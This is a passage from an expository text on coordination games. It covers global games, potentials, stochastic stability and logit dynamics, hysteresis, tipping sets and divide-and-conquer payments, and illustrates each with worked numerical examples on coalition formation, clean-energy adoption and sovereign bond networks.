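where C(N − 1, m) is the number of ways to choose *m* people from N − 1.

Players don't need to carry out the elimination themselves. Morris and Shin point out that players will make the same choice if they estimate *θ* from their own signal, treat every share of joiners as equally likely, and choose the better option. The belief about shares is inaccurate away from the cutoff, but it still leads to the right choice.

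### A cutoff for clean energy

Heijmans applies this reasoning to the game in which clean energy becomes cheaper as more countries adopt it. Countries don't know the benefit *b* that each adoption brings to everyone, but each sees a private estimate with a small error. Heijmans proves that essentially one strategy survives the elimination. A country switches if its estimate is above

B* = [c(1) + c(2) + … + c(N)] / N − d,

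the average cost of clean energy minus the cost of fossil energy, and otherwise it does not.

Suppose there are five countries, fossil energy costs each user 2, and clean energy costs a lone user 10, falling to 9, 8, 7 and 6 per user as others switch. The average clean-energy cost is 8, which is 6 more than the fossil cost, so the cutoff is 6. Each country gets 5*b* − 6 if all five switch and −2 if none does, so all five are better off switching together when *b* is above 0.8.

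| Benefit *b* | Equilibria when countries know *b* | Outcome with very small private errors | Better for all countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.8 | nobody switches | nobody switches | nobody switches |
| 0.8 to 4 | nobody switches | nobody switches | everyone switches |
| 4 to 6 | both | nobody switches | everyone switches |
| 6 to 8 | both | everyone switches | everyone switches |
| above 8 | everyone switches | everyone switches | everyone switches |

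When *b* is below 4, a country would rather keep fossil energy even if all the others switched, so free riding prevents the switch. When *b* is between 4 and 6, each country would switch if it were confident that the others would, but it isn't confident enough. For example, if *b* is 5, a country that switches loses 3 if nobody else does and gains 1 if everyone else does, for an average loss of 1.

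Heijmans shows that countries may fail to coordinate on the better equilibrium even when they all know it is better. Many models of environmental treaties assume that they will succeed.

Countries can also end up divided when *b* is near the cutoff. Suppose that errors are at most 0.1 in either direction and *b* is 6.05. Each country then has a 75% chance of estimating *b* to be above 6, and there is about a 76% chance that some countries switch and others don't. Such a split is consistent with the theory, but it becomes rarer as the errors shrink.

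### What the result requires

Complementarity makes the elimination work, because each player who becomes certain to join makes joining more attractive to the others. Morris and Shin show that if the gain from joining at the cutoff falls as membership rises, the cutoff is not an equilibrium for some patterns of error. Bank runs raise this difficulty because once a bank runs short of cash, each further withdrawal leaves less for the others who withdraw, so withdrawing can become less attractive as more people do it. Itay Goldstein and Ady Pauzner still found a single equilibrium in such a model, but their proof assumes errors are equally likely anywhere within a range.

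The elimination also cannot start unless players think it possible, though perhaps very unlikely, that joining is the better choice whatever the others do, and likewise that staying out is. Suppose the five countries knew that *b* was at least 4.5. Then no estimate would be low enough to make staying out the better choice whatever the others did. There would be an equilibrium in which every country switches regardless of its estimate, and another in which each switches only if its estimate is above 6.

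Finally, players must learn about the payoffs mainly from private signals with small errors, and they must not share these signals. In the investment example, a player who doesn't invest gains nothing from the other's choice. Morris and Shin note that the two players could therefore report their signals truthfully and invest whenever *θ* seemed to be above 0. Without talking, they would invest only when it seemed to be above 0.5.

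As the errors vanish, the prediction can depend only on the actual payoffs and the pattern of errors. Players' initial beliefs about the payoffs stop affecting it. Basteck, Daniëls and Heinemann (2009), in *Characterising Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, proved that it also doesn't matter which feature of the payoffs is uncertain. In the ten-player example, the dividing line would be 5.5 whether players were unsure of *c* or of the value of a fellow member.

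### When the pattern of errors matters

van Damme and Carlsson's result for two players has two parts. Only one outcome survives as the errors vanish, and it is the same outcome for every pattern of errors. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner, in *Equilibrium selection in global games with strategic complementarities*, extended the first part to any number of players and choices, provided there is complementarity. They found that the second part can fail.

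In an example with three players in a ring, joining costs each player *c* and brings a benefit of 1 if the next player also joins, whatever the remaining player does. If all errors follow the same distribution, a player at the cutoff thinks the next player is equally likely to be above or below it, so everyone joins when *c* is below 1/2.

Now suppose that the errors, measured in some tiny unit, differ between the players:

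| Player | Equally likely errors |
|---|---|
| A | −3, −1, 4 |
| B | −4, 1, 3 |
| C | −2, 0, 2 |

Each player's errors average zero, but A's error is higher than B's in five of the nine possible combinations, B's is higher than C's in five, and C's is higher than A's in five. Spreading each error over a narrow range makes the distributions continuous, as the theorem requires, without changing these odds. If B's payoff depends on A, C's on B and A's on C, a player at the cutoff thinks the player they depend on is 5/9 likely to join. Everyone now joins when *c* is below 5/9. If the dependencies run the other way, 5/9 becomes 4/9. At a *c* of 0.53, whether everyone or nobody joins depends only on the pattern of errors.

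When identical players have two choices, the predicted outcome cannot depend on the details of their private information. Basteck and colleagues list the cases in which the number of players and choices is enough to rule out such dependence. Games with two players and two choices are among them, but there are counterexamples with three or more players who are not identical. One is a model of currency attacks with a single large trader and many small ones, where the outcome depends on how accurate the large trader's information is compared with that of the others.

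The prediction for the ten-player example doesn't depend on the pattern of errors, because the game has a potential. Frankel and colleagues proved that in games like this, the predicted coalition is always the one with the highest potential. The ring has no potential, because each player affects a neighbour who doesn't affect them in return.

### Public information

Information that everyone shares can bring back more than one equilibrium. Suppose that the two investors also see a public forecast of *θ* with a standard deviation of *τ*, while their private errors have a standard deviation of *σ*. Morris and Shin found that there is only one equilibrium for every possible forecast if

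(σ² / τ⁴) × (σ² + τ²) / (σ² + 2τ²) ≤ 2π,

and more than one for some forecasts if not. With *τ* at 0.2 and *σ* at 0.1, the left side is about 3.5, well below 2π, which is about 6.3. If *σ* rises to 0.2, the left side is about 16.7. A forecast of 0.5 then allows three equilibria, in which players invest if they expect *θ* to be above about 0.03, 0.5 or 0.97.

When private signals are inaccurate, players rely mostly on the forecast, and each can be fairly sure what the other expects. This removes the doubts that drove the elimination, so confidence and pessimism can each be self-fulfilling. More accurate public information can therefore make the outcome harder to predict, while more accurate private information makes it easier.

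Even when there is only one equilibrium, a forecast changes players' estimates of *θ* and also what they expect each other to do, which affects how high an estimate they need before investing. With *τ* at 0.2 and *σ* at 0.1, players who see a forecast of 0.4 invest only if they expect *θ* to be above about 0.73. A forecast of 0.6 lowers this cutoff to 0.27, so a player whose overall estimate is 0.6 would invest after the better forecast but not after the worse one.

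Morris and Shin see evidence of this effect in Michael Chwe's study of commercials during the Super Bowl. Everyone who watches knows that many others are watching too. Chwe found that advertisers paid extra for such large audiences when selling goods that people prefer to buy if others do, like Macintosh computers or beer, but not when selling goods like batteries.

Market prices can also act as public information, because traders reveal what they know through the price. George-Marios Angeletos and Iván Werning showed in 2006 that this can restore multiple equilibria when private information is accurate enough.

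### Predictions that survive any small doubt

Global games cover only one kind of uncertainty, in which players observe the same uncertain payoffs with separate errors. In 1997, Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris proposed a stricter test. It considers every game in which the payoffs are almost certainly those in the model, but players may have any information about the rare exceptions, even if that information is closely linked between players. An equilibrium is robust to incomplete information if each of these games has an equilibrium in which players almost always make the same choices as in the original one.

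Takashi Ui showed that an equilibrium passes this test if its potential is higher than that of every other outcome. In the ten-player example, the large coalition is therefore robust when *c* is below 5.5, and the small one when *c* is above 5.5.

In the ring of three, neither outcome is robust when *c* is between 1/3 and 2/3. To see why, suppose the players receive three consecutive numbers. In rare cases, a player receives a very low number, learns that their own cost is prohibitive, and stays out. Each player's neighbour has the next lower number, except that the neighbour of the player with the lowest number has the highest. Players see only their own number, so they think there is a 2/3 chance that their neighbour's is lower.

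If everyone with a lower number stays out, joining brings a benefit of at most 1/3 on average. So when *c* is above 1/3, the next player stays out, and then the one after that, until nobody joins. But if very low numbers mean that joining is free, the same process makes everyone join whenever *c* is below 2/3. When *c* is between 1/3 and 2/3, a tiny change in the players' information can therefore make everyone join or make everyone stay out.

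Daisuke Oyama and Satoru Takahashi found in 2020 what an equilibrium in which everyone joins needs in order to pass the test. It is enough to have a monotone potential, a function *v* that is highest when everyone joins and satisfies

λ_i g_i(S) ≥ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)

for every player *i* and coalition *S*, where λ_i is a positive number for each player. An ordinary potential must match each player's gain exactly, but this function only has to rise by no more than a fixed multiple of it. Oyama and Takahashi proved that in almost all games with two choices and complementarity, such a function is also necessary. Without one, some nearby game forces everyone to stay out. In the ring, the function exists only when *c* is below 1/3.

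Kajii and Morris started from a model in which players know the payoffs. *Incomplete Information Robustness* (Morris and Ui, 2026) extended the test to models in which players are already unsure of them. Some of these games have no robust equilibrium of the usual kind. In one example, two players want to make the same choice in one situation and different choices in another, but neither knows which situation they are in. In every ordinary equilibrium, each player succeeds half the time. In a nearby game, tiny differences in their information let them coordinate almost perfectly, although neither learns which situation they are in.

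This problem does not arise in games with complementarity and a potential, as long as only one equilibrium has the highest average potential. Morris and Ui proved that this equilibrium is robust. Their example, in which two players can invest in a project, does not need signals so extreme that a player can ignore what the other does. If both invest, each gets 0.9 in the best state, 0.81 in the next, then 0.729, and so on. A lone investor gets 1 less. Each player generally knows only that the state is one of two neighbouring ones.

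Always investing, never investing, and investing only in good enough states are all equilibria. If each state is 1% less likely than the one before, only the third is robust, and players stop investing when the project's value falls to roughly one half. Risk dominance gives the same cutoff, even though the better choice always depends on what the other player does.

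## Predicting the outcome from past membership and repeated choices

The predictions from the potential and from the theory of global games don't depend on who belongs to the coalition today. But people often face the choice more than once, as when subscribers renew a contract or firms replace old equipment, and they can usually see who already belongs. Suppose players reconsider from time to time, and each then picks the better option given the current membership. Game theorists call this a best response. The rule is short-sighted because players don't consider how others will react, but it may be realistic in large groups where each person has little influence.

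### Where a given membership can lead

In the ten-player example with *c* at 6.5, players 4 to 9 each want to belong if they see at least seven other members. The outcome depends on who belongs at the start.

| Members at the start | Members who want to leave | Outsiders who want to join | Possible final coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 4 to 6 | nobody | {1, 2, 3} |
| 1 to 7 | 4 to 7 | 8 and 9 | {1, 2, 3} or {1, …, 9} |
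| 1 to 8 | nobody | 9 | {1, …, 9} |

When players 1 to 7 are members, the first move determines whether the coalition grows or shrinks. If one of players 4 to 7 leaves, the other three have only five fellow members each, so they leave too. If player 8 or 9 joins first, players 4 to 7 have enough fellow members to stay, and the other of players 8 and 9 then joins as well. Four players want to leave and two want to join, so if each is equally likely to move first, the coalition has a two in three chance of shrinking.

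Neary gives a method for finding the smallest and largest self-sustaining coalitions that best responses can reach from any starting membership. The smallest results when members leave until no remaining member wants to, and outsiders then join until no more want to. The largest results when, from the same starting membership, outsiders join first and members then leave. Neary calls the range between the two coalitions the equilibrium envelope. With *n* players, each calculation takes at most 2*n* moves.

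The method relies on complementarity. As in the join pass, later arrivals never make a member want to leave, so the coalition is self-sustaining once entries stop. Players cannot reach a smaller self-sustaining coalition by moving in a different order, because those who stay through all the departures always have at least each other as partners and so would not leave under any order.

The number of members is not enough to predict the outcome. Players 4 to 9 also make up a coalition of six, but unlike players 1 to 6, they could end up in the large coalition. Players 1 to 3 are still outside and want to join. If they join first, membership reaches nine and stays there. If players 4 to 9 leave first, only the small coalition forms. A coalition may therefore be able to grow further when its keenest supporters haven't joined yet.

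The final coalition can also fall between the two limits. Suppose again that the cost is 4.5 for players 4 to 6 and 6.5 for players 7 to 9, so that {1, …, 6} is self-sustaining too. If players 1 to 3 and 7 to 9 are members at the start, the coalition ends with three members when departures come first and nine when entries come first. If entries and departures alternate, players 4, 5 and 6 replace players 7, 8 and 9 one at a time, leaving players 1 to 6.

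However, some equilibria within the envelope cannot be reached. In Neary's six-player network, A to E form a chain, F is linked only to C, and each player wants to join when more than 60% of their neighbours have. If B, C, D and E belong at the start, the envelope contains all four equilibria, but best responses cannot lead to {A, B, C, F}. D would have to leave, but D leaves only after C has left, and C leaves only while F is outside. Once C and D have left, F won't join without C, and C won't return without F.

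A best response can narrow the envelope but never widen it, even if several players move at once. However, simultaneous moves can go on forever. In the earlier coordination problem, suppose that A has joined and B has not. A wants to leave and B wants to join, so if they always move at the same time, they keep swapping places, and the envelope still contains both the empty and the full coalition.

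### When a temporary change has lasting effects

If *c* changes slowly enough for players to adjust, membership depends on whether *c* is rising or falling. In the table, membership starts at nine when *c* rises from 2 and at three when *c* falls from 9.

| Cost *c* | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members as *c* rises from 2 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 3 |
| Members as *c* falls from 9 | 9 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
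| Members in the coalition with the highest potential | 9 | 9 | 9 | 3 | 3 |

Economists and physicists use the term hysteresis for this dependence on the past. Because both coalitions are self-sustaining when *c* is between 3 and 8, a temporary change in *c* can have permanent effects. If *c* rises from 5 to 9 for long enough that players 4 to 9 leave, they stay out when it returns to 5. The prediction based on the potential depends only on the current cost, so it switches at 5.5 whether *c* is rising or falling.

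*The Effect of Hysteresis on Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (Romero, 2011) predicts when hysteresis occurs in a game where everyone's payoff depends on the lowest effort in the group. Laboratory experiments with human subjects confirmed the predictions.

### Occasional mistakes

Best responses alone can lead players out of a self-sustaining coalition only when a player is indifferent. In *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, Mailath, Kandori and Rob (1993) added a small chance that players do something else by mistake, and called these mistakes mutations. Weidenholzer (2010), in *Coordination Games and Local Interactions*, points out that mutations can also represent deliberate experiments or newcomers who don't know the history. Occasionally, enough mutations occur close together to move the players from one equilibrium to another. An equilibrium is stochastically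 stable if players continue to spend a positive share of their time there as the chance of a mutation shrinks towards zero.

Counting mistakes is enough to find the stochastically stable coalition in the ten-player example. When *c* is 6.5, four outsiders must join the small coalition by mistake before another player sees seven members and wants to join. Only two members need to leave the large coalition by mistake before others want to follow.

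| Cost *c* | Mistakes needed to leave the small coalition | Mistakes needed to leave the large coalition | Stochastically stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| between 3 and 4 | 1 | 5 | large |
| between 4 and 5 | 2 | 4 | large |
| between 5 and 6 | 3 | 3 | both |
| between 6 and 7 | 4 | 2 | small |
| between 7 and 8 | 5 | 1 | small |

When *c* is 6.5 and each mistake has probability *ε*, the small coalition lasts for an average time roughly proportional to 1/ε⁴, and the large one for an average time roughly proportional to 1/ε². If mistakes become ten times rarer, the share of time spent in the large coalition therefore falls about a hundredfold.

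Mailath and colleagues found that the risk-dominant equilibrium is stochastically stable in a large population of identical players who are all equally likely to meet. For example, if players want to join once 40% of the others have, it takes fewer mistakes to fill an empty coalition than to empty a full one. Weidenholzer reports that Peyton Young reached the same conclusion in 1993 for games between different groups, such as buyers and sellers, in which players respond to a small sample of past choices.

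### Mistakes that depend on their cost

Counting mistakes treats a costly mistake as no less likely than a cheap one. The logit rule makes costly mistakes rarer. A player who reconsiders, and would gain *g* by being in the coalition, chooses to belong with probability

e^(g/η) / (1 + e^(g/η)),

where *η* measures how noisy the choices are. If *η* is 0.5, a player who would lose 0.5 by joining does so 27% of the time, and one who would lose 3.5 does so 0.09% of the time.

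If players reconsider one at a time, their long-run behaviour depends on the potential, the single function whose changes match each player's gain. Take two coalitions that differ only in whether player *i* belongs. The chance of *i* joining the smaller one, divided by the chance of *i* leaving the larger one, is e^(g/η), and *g* is also the difference in potential. Moves in the two directions therefore balance if the long-run frequency of each coalition *S* is proportional to

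e^(P(S)/η).

At a *c* of 6.5, the small coalition has a potential of 1.5 and the large one −4.5, so the small coalition is about 400 times as common as the large one when *η* is 1 and about 163,000 times as common when *η* is 0.5. As *η* approaches zero, players spend almost all their time in the coalition with the highest potential. *The Strength of Local Structures in Decentralized Network Formation* (2025) proves that, when several equilibria tie for the highest potential, players spend equal time in each as the noise vanishes. The logit rule can also favor one coalition when both take the same number of mistakes to leave. For example, when *c* is 5.8, leaving either coalition takes three mistakes, but the small one has the higher potential.

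*Coordination problems on networks revisited* (2021) uses the same result for players who respond only to their neighbours. The long-run outcome can then be found by locating the global maximum of the potential, without following the players' moves.

The potential also helps to estimate how long each coalition lasts. At a *c* of 6.5, the four players who join the small coalition by mistake lose 3.5, 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5, so the potential falls by 8. Two players who leave the large coalition by mistake lose 1.5 and then 0.5, so the potential falls by only 2. At a *c* of 4.5, leaving the small coalition takes a fall of 2 in the potential, and leaving the large one takes a fall of 8.

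The next table gives the average number of decisions before players move from one coalition to the other when *η* is 0.5. For simplicity, the calculation assumes that players 1 to 3 always belong, player 10 never does, and a randomly chosen player from the other six makes each decision.

| Cost *c* | From small to large | From large to small |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 67 | 7.5 million |
| 5.5 | 3,900 | 3,900 |
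| 6.5 | 7.5 million | 67 |

The waits are very sensitive to noise. If *η* is 0.25 instead, 67 decisions become about 1,500, and 7.5 million become about 39 trillion.

### Which mistakes people make

The long-run prediction can change if mistakes are more common in one equilibrium than in the other. Weidenholzer illustrates this objection, due to Bergin and Lipman, with 101 players and a threshold of 40%. It takes 40 mistakes to fill the empty coalition and 60 to empty the full one, so the full coalition is stochastically stable. The prediction switches to the empty coalition if people are less happy in the full one and make mistakes there with probability *ε*, compared with *ε*² in the empty one. Each mistake in the empty coalition then counts as two, so leaving it takes the equivalent of 80 mistakes, more than the 60 needed to leave the full one.

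Another weakness, which Kim and Wong found, is that adding a third option that is always worse than the other two can reverse the prediction. This can happen because a single player who picks that option by mistake may change what is best for everyone else.

People may also copy successful players instead of working out their own best response. Weidenholzer reports that when players meet at random and imitate whoever does best, the equilibrium with the higher payoff can prevail even if it is riskier. That equilibrium can also prevail when players can move to places where others have made the better choice, but if some players cannot move, both equilibria may persist in different places.

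### Large groups and local contacts

When everyone responds to total membership, the wait for the long-run outcome can grow exponentially with the number of players. In the example with a threshold of 40%, a group of 11 needs four mistakes to fill an empty coalition, and a group of 101 needs 40. If everyone reconsiders in every period and makes a mistake 10% of the time, at least four people out of 11 make a mistake at the same time about once in 54 periods. At least 40 out of 101 do so about once in 230 trillion periods.

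Mailath and colleagues illustrated this with the QWERTY keyboard. Even if another layout were better, enough typists would be very unlikely to switch independently at about the same time. *Stochastic learning dynamics and speed of convergence in population games* shows that waiting times can grow exponentially even in games with very simple payoffs, if each player's choices are subject to separate random shocks.

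Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, compared this kind of population with one in which players interact only with a few neighbours. Suppose the 101 players stand in a circle, and each responds to the two nearest players on either side. If two adjacent players join by mistake, the next player along has two out of four neighbours in the coalition, which is more than 40%, and joins too. Once three in a row belong, none of them wants to leave, and membership spreads around the circle. Two mistakes can therefore fill the coalition, however many players there are, while emptying it takes at least 33 when there are 101 players.

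Local contacts also make the prediction less sensitive to how mistakes occur. If each mistake in the empty coalition counted as two, as in Bergin and Lipman's objection, filling the circle would take the equivalent of only four mistakes. But local contacts speed up the spread of the risk-dominant choice even when it is the worse one. With a threshold of 60%, staying out would spread around the circle.

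Long waits also depend on mistakes being rare. Take a large population in which nobody belongs at first and each person gains 3*x* − 1 by joining, where *x* is the share who have joined. When *η* is 0.3, membership rises to about 6% and stalls, because it would have to pass about 18% to keep growing. When *η* is 0.5, enough people join by mistake to attract others, and membership climbs to about 98% without any rare coincidence. This helps explain how *The speed of innovation diffusion in social networks* can put an upper limit on the expected time for an innovation to spread through any network, whatever its size.

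### Two thresholds for a lasting network

Dong and Wu (2026), in *Building a Sovereign Benchmark*, compared the conditions under which a large user base can last with those under which it prevails in the long run. In their model, financial institutions decide whether to maintain the systems needed to use a government's bonds as collateral and for hedging. An institution with cost *c* gains

bA − c

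by taking part, where *A* is the share of institutions that already do and *b* is the quality of the bonds. Quality is higher when the bonds are easier to trade and when holders receive more of the promised payment. Costs differ between institutions, and F(c) is the share with costs below *c*. Adoption is in equilibrium when A = F(bA).

Dong and Wu assume that very low costs are rare and that the distribution of costs has a single peak. Nobody wants to be the only user, so zero adoption is always an equilibrium. A positive level of adoption can last only if quality reaches

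b_f = the smallest value of c / F(c).

Above this threshold there are two positive equilibria. The lower one is the critical mass that adoption must pass to reach the higher one.

For example, suppose F(c) = c² / (1 + c²). Then c / F(c) equals c + 1/c, which has a minimum of 2 at c = 1, so the first threshold is 2. At that quality, half the institutions take part in the only positive equilibrium.

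Dong and Wu then apply the logit rule. In a large population, the potential per institution is

P(A) = bA²/2 − C(A),

where C(A) is the total cost of participation when the share *A* with the lowest costs takes part. High adoption has a higher potential than zero adoption only when *b* is above

b_p = the smallest value of 2C(A) / A².

In the example, this second threshold is about 2.17.

| Quality *b* | Critical mass | High adoption | Long-run outcome |
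|---|---|---|---|
| below 2 | none | none | nobody |
| 2.1 | 35% | 65% | nobody |
| 2.5 | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 13% | 87% | 87% |

Dong and Wu prove that the second threshold is always higher than the first but less than twice as high. At a quality of b_f, the benefit just covers the cost of the last institution to take part. At every lower level of adoption, the benefit is less than the cost of the last participant, so the potential falls from zero adoption to the positive equilibrium. Quality must therefore rise further before high adoption has the higher potential. But the total cost is less than it would be if every participating institution had the same cost as the last one. If quality doubled, the benefit term in the potential would be larger than this total, so high adoption would already have the higher potential.

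Starting a network can take much higher quality than either threshold. A share A₀ below the level at which positive adoption first becomes possible, which is 50% in the example, will grow only if

b > F⁻¹(A₀) / A₀,

where F⁻¹(A₀) is the cost of the last user when the cheapest A₀ take part. In the example, an initial share of 20% needs a quality above 2.5, 10% needs 3.3, and 1% needs about 10. At a quality of 2.5, a network that starts with 10% of institutions therefore collapses, even though the long-run prediction is 80%. To recover by chance, it would need a fall in potential of about 14 with 1,000 institutions and 136 with 10,000, so the wait grows exponentially with their number. (Dong and Wu also show how a temporary payment to users could get such a network past its critical mass.)

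They then ask how much debt a government can issue without losing the network. At first, more debt makes the bonds easier to trade and raises their quality. Beyond some point, more debt spreads the same resources over more promises to repay, and quality falls. High adoption can last over one range of debt levels, but it prevails in the long run only over a narrower range. In the example, if quality never rises above 2.1, no debt level makes high adoption prevail in the long run, although an established network can still survive.

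At the upper end of the wider range, a slight increase in debt makes adoption drop from 50% to zero. The price of the bonds also falls because investors lose the network's services, even though the expected repayment has hardly changed. A slight reduction in debt would raise quality above 2 again, but the users would not come back, since each would have to return alone.

### How far ahead to look

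Both predictions can be correct for the same game, but over different lengths of time. Dong and Wu prove that, over any fixed period, a large population with little noise closely follows the path set by its initial adoption. Given unlimited time, a population of any fixed size visits all its possible coalitions, and the potential determines how often it visits each one. Whether to use history or the long-run prediction therefore depends on how the expected wait compares with the period of interest.

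Suppose each of players 4 to 9 reconsiders once a year and *η* is 0.5. If *c* is 6.5, the 67 decisions needed to move from the large coalition to the small one take about 11 years on average. Current membership therefore predicts next year's outcome well, but the potential is a better predictor of the outcome 50 years from now. If the small coalition is already in place, it lasts more than a million years on average, and both methods give the same prediction. When *c* is 5.5, each coalition lasts about 650 years, so current membership is the better predictor for any practical purpose.

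History matters most in large groups where everyone responds to total membership and independent mistakes are rare. Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues, in *Metastability of Logit Dynamics for Coordination Games*, found that such a group can stay close to one pattern of choices for a very long time, and that a little information about the starting point is enough to predict which one. The long-run prediction is more useful in small groups, in groups where people respond mainly to a few neighbours, and in groups where newcomers or frequent experiments keep changing the membership.

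Near the critical mass, past membership does not clearly predict the outcome, because the order of the next few moves can decide it. The long-run prediction also assumes that payoffs stay the same until it comes true. If *c* is likely to change within 20 years, a prediction that takes centuries to come true is of little use, and knowing whether *c* will pass 3 or 8, where one of the two coalitions stops being self-sustaining, is more important.

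## Moving a group from the small coalition to the large one

When *c* is 6.5 in the ten-player example, replacing the small coalition with the large one raises total payoffs from 4.5 to 31.5 and makes nobody worse off. But players who reconsider once a year and rarely make mistakes could take more than a million years to make this change by chance. They might instead agree to join together, or adopt an entry rule that protects early members. If neither works, a sponsor can recruit players, pay them or insure them. The sponsor might be a government, the company behind a new standard, or players 1 to 3, who would each gain 6 from the change.

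### Recruiting a tipping set

Players 4 to 9 each want at least seven fellow members, so four of them must join players 1 to 3 before the other two will follow. The four want to leave until one of the other two joins, as in the earlier case where players 1 to 7 were members at the start.

The sponsor therefore has to keep the four in the coalition until the fifth joins. Each of the four loses 0.5 during the wait, so the sponsor may need to bind them with a contract or cover their losses. Any four of the six will do. Player 10 could replace one of them, but would lose 6 during the wait instead of 0.5, and would leave afterwards.

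Heal and Kunreuther (2011), in *Tipping Climate Negotiations*, call such a group a tipping set, meaning that once its members have joined, the only equilibrium is for everyone else to join too. The ten-player example differs because player 10 never follows, so the aim there is to bring in players 4 to 9. Heal and Kunreuther assume that each new member raises everyone else's gain from joining by at least some fixed amount, so enough new members will turn the others' losses into gains. They prove that, if there are enough players, some tipping set leaves at least two players outside it, who then join.

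Even a large population can have a small tipping set. If sixty players, instead of six, had a cost of 6.5, four recruits would still tip the rest. But if benefits depended on the share of players who belonged, as in Dong and Wu's model of government bonds, the number of recruits needed would grow with the population.

In Heal and Kunreuther's first example, each of ten players gets a payoff of 0.5 by staying out, or a payoff equal to the number of other members by joining. Nobody joining and everybody joining are both equilibria. If any one player joins, each of the others can get at least 1 by following, so a single player is a tipping set. The full coalition is also hard to undo, because a member prefers to leave only after all nine others have left.

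In Heal and Kunreuther's second example, player *i* gets 0.91*i* by staying out, so players with higher numbers are more reluctant to join. Heal and Kunreuther state that everybody joining is still an equilibrium, and that only player 10 can tip the others into it. The example as printed in 2011 fails, because player 10 gets 9 when all ten join but would get 9.1 outside. If player 10 leaves, player 9 has eight fellow members and prefers the 8.19 available outside, and the others then leave in turn until nobody remains. Player 10 can still draw in the other nine, but they will stay only as long as something keeps player 10 in the coalition.

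Replacing 0.91 with 0.89 restores both equilibria, because player 10 then gets only 8.9 outside. If player 10 joins first, player 1 compares 1 with 0.89 and joins, player 2 compares 2 with 1.78 and joins, and so on. Player 9 can also tip the rest, since player 10 will join once the other nine have joined. If player 8 joins first, players 1 to 7 will follow, but player 9 will compare 8 with 8.01 and stay out.

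Heal and Kunreuther also state that the smallest tipping set consists of the players whose joining does most for others. In the second example, though, everyone has the same effect on others, and only the most reluctant players can tip the rest. Recruiting player 1, who will follow anyone, would be a waste. A sponsor therefore has to consider reluctance as well as influence.

Heal and Kunreuther suggest that climate negotiations may have a tipping set, and cite unleaded petrol and the Montreal Protocol as precedents. Countries that join can share the cost of developing clean technology, their firms lose less business as competitors adopt the same rules, and outsiders may face carbon tariffs. The European Union had already cut emissions and urged others to do the same, but not all had followed, so Heal and Kunreuther conclude that the EU is not a tipping set by itself. It might form one with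 China, because both had helped to make solar panels cheaper and other countries would take a joint threat of carbon tariffs seriously. But they do not estimate whether these effects are large enough to make every other country join.

A sponsor that knows which players to recruit still has to persuade them. In the ten-player example, the first of the four recruits would lose 3.5 if nobody else joined, so the four face a smaller version of the original coordination problem.

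### Paying recruits one after another

A sponsor can solve this problem by ranking the six players and offering each enough to make joining worthwhile even if nobody ranked lower joins. Each payment must be slightly higher than the figure in the table, so that the player strictly gains by joining.

| Place in the ranking | Members already in | Payment | Final payoff if all six join |
|---|---|---|---|
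| First | 3 | 3.5 | 5 |
| Second | 4 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Third | 5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Fourth | 6 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Fifth | 7 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Sixth | 8 | 0 | 1.5 |

The payments add up to just over 8. The sponsor can make all the offers on the same day, because the ranking matters only for the players' reasoning. The first recruit gains by joining even if the other five refuse. The second can work this out, and so gains by joining even if the last four refuse. The same reasoning applies to each later recruit, so the large coalition is the only equilibrium. The total of 8 also equals the drop in potential that players must overcome to leave the small coalition by mistake, since both add up the losses of the first four players to join.

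Economists call this strategy divide and conquer. *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities* (Segal, 2003) studies what happens when a sponsor cannot choose which equilibrium the players will reach, or cannot offer them different contracts. In the ten-player example, a sponsor who could choose the equilibrium would pay nothing. A sponsor who cannot choose it but can offer players different contracts pays just over 8 in total. If the sponsor must also pay all six players the same amount, whatever the others do, then being sure of success requires offering each just over 3.5, or 21 in total.

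Unequal treatment therefore makes the strategy affordable. But the first recruit ends up with 5 and the last two with 1.5 each, although all six have the same costs and contribute equally. Nobody does worse than in the small coalition, where each of the six gets nothing, but players have good reason to compete for the best-rewarded places. A sponsor could at least assign those places by lot.

*Incentives and Discrimination* (Winter, 2024) gives a more extreme example. Three workers have effort costs of 1, 1.00001 and 1.00002. Their project has a one in eight chance of success if nobody works, and each person who works doubles the chance. An employer who can pay only for success, and wants to be sure that everyone works, should promise them 8, 4.00004 and 2.00004. The first worker must be willing to work alone, which raises the chance of success only from one eighth to one quarter. The third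 can count on the other two working, and raises the chance from one half to certainty. Winter proves that the best scheme pays every worker a different amount exactly when each additional worker raises the chance of success by more than the one before.

The offers also have to be public. The second recruit in the ten-player example will accept 2.5 only if they know that the first has an offer of more than 3.5. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017), in *Private contracting with externalities*, found that divide-and-conquer offers can arise in equilibrium when they are public, but not when they are private and a player who receives an unexpected offer keeps the same beliefs about the others' offers.

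When players differ in influence, the order of recruitment affects the total cost. Suppose player 4's membership is worth 2 to each other member instead of 1. If the sponsor recruits player 4 first, for 3.5, the next two recruits need only 1.5 and 0.5, and the rest join without payment. The total is 5.5. If player 4 comes last, the sponsor still has to pay 8. Chan proves more generally, in *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts*, that the sponsor should start with players who affect others more than others affect them. In the class of games Chan studies, this approach is best for any sponsor who is more pessimistic about which equilibrium will form than the potential would suggest.

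### Paying every recruit the same

A less pessimistic sponsor can give each of the six players just over 1. This lowers their effective cost from 6.5 to just under 5.5, which gives the large coalition the higher potential. The total is just over 6, less than the 8 needed for ranked payments. But joining is still not always the better choice, because a lone recruit would lose almost 2.5. The small coalition therefore remains self-sustaining if everyone knows the payoffs.

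Heijmans (2023), in *Unraveling Coordination Problems*, shows why such a modest payment can work when players are slightly unsure of the payoffs and receive private signals. The payment makes each player willing to join after a slightly worse signal. The others know this, so they become more willing to join too, which encourages the first player further. For identical players, the payment needed is

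cost of joining − average benefit,

where the average treats every number of other joiners as equally likely. For players 4 to 9 this average is again 5.5, so the payment is 6.5 − 5.5 = 1.

For a smaller example, suppose two players can each pay 3 to join a project that is worth 4 to each of them, but only if both join. A sponsor who fears the worst has to pay one of them just over 3. If the players have small private doubts, paying each of them just over 1 is enough, or just over 2 in total.

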